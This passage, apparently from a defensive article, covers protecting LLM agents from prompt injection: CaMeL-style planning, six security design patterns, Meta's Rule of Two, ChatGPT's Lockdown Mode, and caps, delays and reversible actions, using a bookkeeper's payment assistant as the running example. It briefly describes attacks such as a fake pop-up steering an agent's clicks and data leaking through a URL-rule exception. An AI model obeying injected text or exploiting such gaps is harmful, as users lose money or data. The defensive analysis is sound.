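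An attacker still can't add a step to such a program, but can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement, and the agent's routine for closing pop-ups took the agent to the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the interpreter receives a click only as a pair of screen coordinates, which don't show whether the click closes a window or sends money. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence against this attack on screen-operating agents will be probabilistic. A firm that wants its payments checked by a rule should therefore give the assistant a payment tool with separate fields for account and amount, and keep the assistant off the bank's website.

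### Narrower designs for narrower tasks

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
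|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | As the user, get it to choose the wrong item on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what those calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
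| Dual LLM | A planning model handles outside data only through labels, without seeing the contents | Supply a false value behind a label |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that comes before the deletion |

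The map-reduce pattern suits part of the bookkeeper's work. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can be wrongly included, but it can't affect how other files are handled. Its author gains very little, because a real invoice in the same place would have been included too.

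Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval.

The bookkeeper's assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, has access to the firm's account and can make payments. The firm could let it read only messages from known suppliers, but an attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox would still reach it. The firm could instead restrict payments to registered accounts, or have the bookkeeper approve each payment.

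If an agent really lacks one of the properties, an injection can't complete the path from hostile text through private data to an outside action. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes, misinformation in its answers, or a user who approves a warning without reading it. Meta also hopes that "oversight agents" will eventually do some of the supervising. The safety of an agent with all three properties would then depend again on the failure rate of a probabilistic guard.

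### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a commercial product that uses deterministic limits. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that OpenAI released for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts on 4 June. It limits or switches off features that connect ChatGPT to outside services, including live web access, agent mode, live connections to other apps and file downloads. ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages, but its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

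The setting blocks the last step of a data theft, when the data leaves. An injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong, according to an OpenAI help page that Willison (2026) quotes. Administrators can also keep particular apps and actions available, and each exception may let stolen data out. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting. Willison welcomes it but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

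Deterministic rules can also contain mistakes. According to Willison, the July 2026 leak from Anthropic's Claude chatbot happened because a rule restricting which web addresses the chatbot could visit also allowed links from pages it had already fetched. Anthropic fixed this by removing that exception.

### Tasks that strict limits rule out

Many people want agents for work that these designs exclude. For example, a user may want an assistant to follow the steps in a supplier's email to claim a refund. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that designs like CaMeL have fundamental difficulty with tasks whose steps come from untrusted data. Meta accepts that its rule doesn't fit some uses in high demand, such as background agents, where a request for approval would interrupt the user or go unread.

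Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models, so developers should build agents that do less. This is good advice for the bookkeeper, because paying invoices follows the same plan every week and fixing that plan in advance sacrifices little usefulness. But if a personal assistant's owner asks for something different every hour, a design that fails many ordinary tasks may be worth much less than the subscription price.

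Users who find the safe setting too restrictive will switch it off and lose its guarantee. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, says Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone" and recommends it for people whose position or data puts them at higher risk. Everyone else still relies mainly on guards that sometimes fail.

A developer can reduce the conflict by restricting specific actions rather than the whole agent. The assistant could read any email and draft any reply, while code controls payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. Willison similarly argues that, when guarding against data theft, an agent usually stays most useful if the developer restricts how it can send data out but still lets it read private files and outside text.

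### Caps, delays and reversible actions

A rule that can't prevent a harmful action can often reduce the harm. The table shows how the tolerable failure rate changes for the imaginary vendor with a loss budget of $1 million a year if code limits the amount an agent can transfer, and if the bank also holds each transfer for a day so customers can cancel it.

| Limit | Average loss per successful attack | Tolerable failure rate | Attacks without a failure needed to verify it |
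|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 2.7 in a million | 1.1 million |
| $10,000 cap | $10,000 | 270 in a million | 11,000 |
| $10,000 cap, and customers cancel 90% of bad transfers | $1,000 | 0.27% | 1,100 |

Together, the two limits raise the acceptable failure rate a thousandfold, which makes the target practical to test. The cap has to apply to the total transferred from an account. If it applies only to single transfers, an attacker who controls the agent can make a hundred transfers of $10,000 and take the full $1 million.

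The delay is less certain than the cap because it works only if somebody notices the bad transfer. The 90% cancellation rate is the success rate of a probabilistic guard, and an invoice that fools the agent may also fool the customer. If customers cancel only half of the bad transfers, the tolerable failure rate drops from 0.27% to 0.055%. Delays also hold up legitimate payments, so a firm might apply them only to accounts it has never paid before.

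But a delay can be very effective against an attack that hits many customers at once. A cap of $10,000 per customer still allows a loss of $10 million if the same email fools a thousand agents on one day. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of noticing the bad transfer before it goes through. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one of the thousand does is over 99.99%. The vendor can then cancel every waiting transfer to the attacker's account. An attacker could avoid this by using many accounts, but would have to obtain them first.

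Deletions are easy to make reversible. The developer can have the agent's delete command move files to an archive for 30 days, and give the agent no command that empties the archive. If restoring a folder costs $100 of somebody's time and losing it for good would cost $100,000, the tolerable failure rate becomes a thousand times higher. Backups have the same effect if the agent can't access them.

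A leak can't be undone, so the limits have to apply before any data leaves. Code can hold outgoing messages to new recipients for review. It can also restrict how much data the agent can read. An agent that answers one customer's question needs only that customer's record. If its access is limited to that record, a successful attack exposes one record, while an attack on an agent with access to the full database might expose 100,000.

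For some actions, limiting what an agent can do can remove the need to prove a guard's failure rate. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has code that pays only registered suppliers, pays each purchase order once, and refuses any bill more than 10% above the amount ordered. Ten padded bills a year on orders of $5,000 each could then cost the firm at most $5,000, even if its learned guard missed all of them. If the firm can accept that loss, it can use the guard to reduce it without first proving how often the guard catches padded bills.
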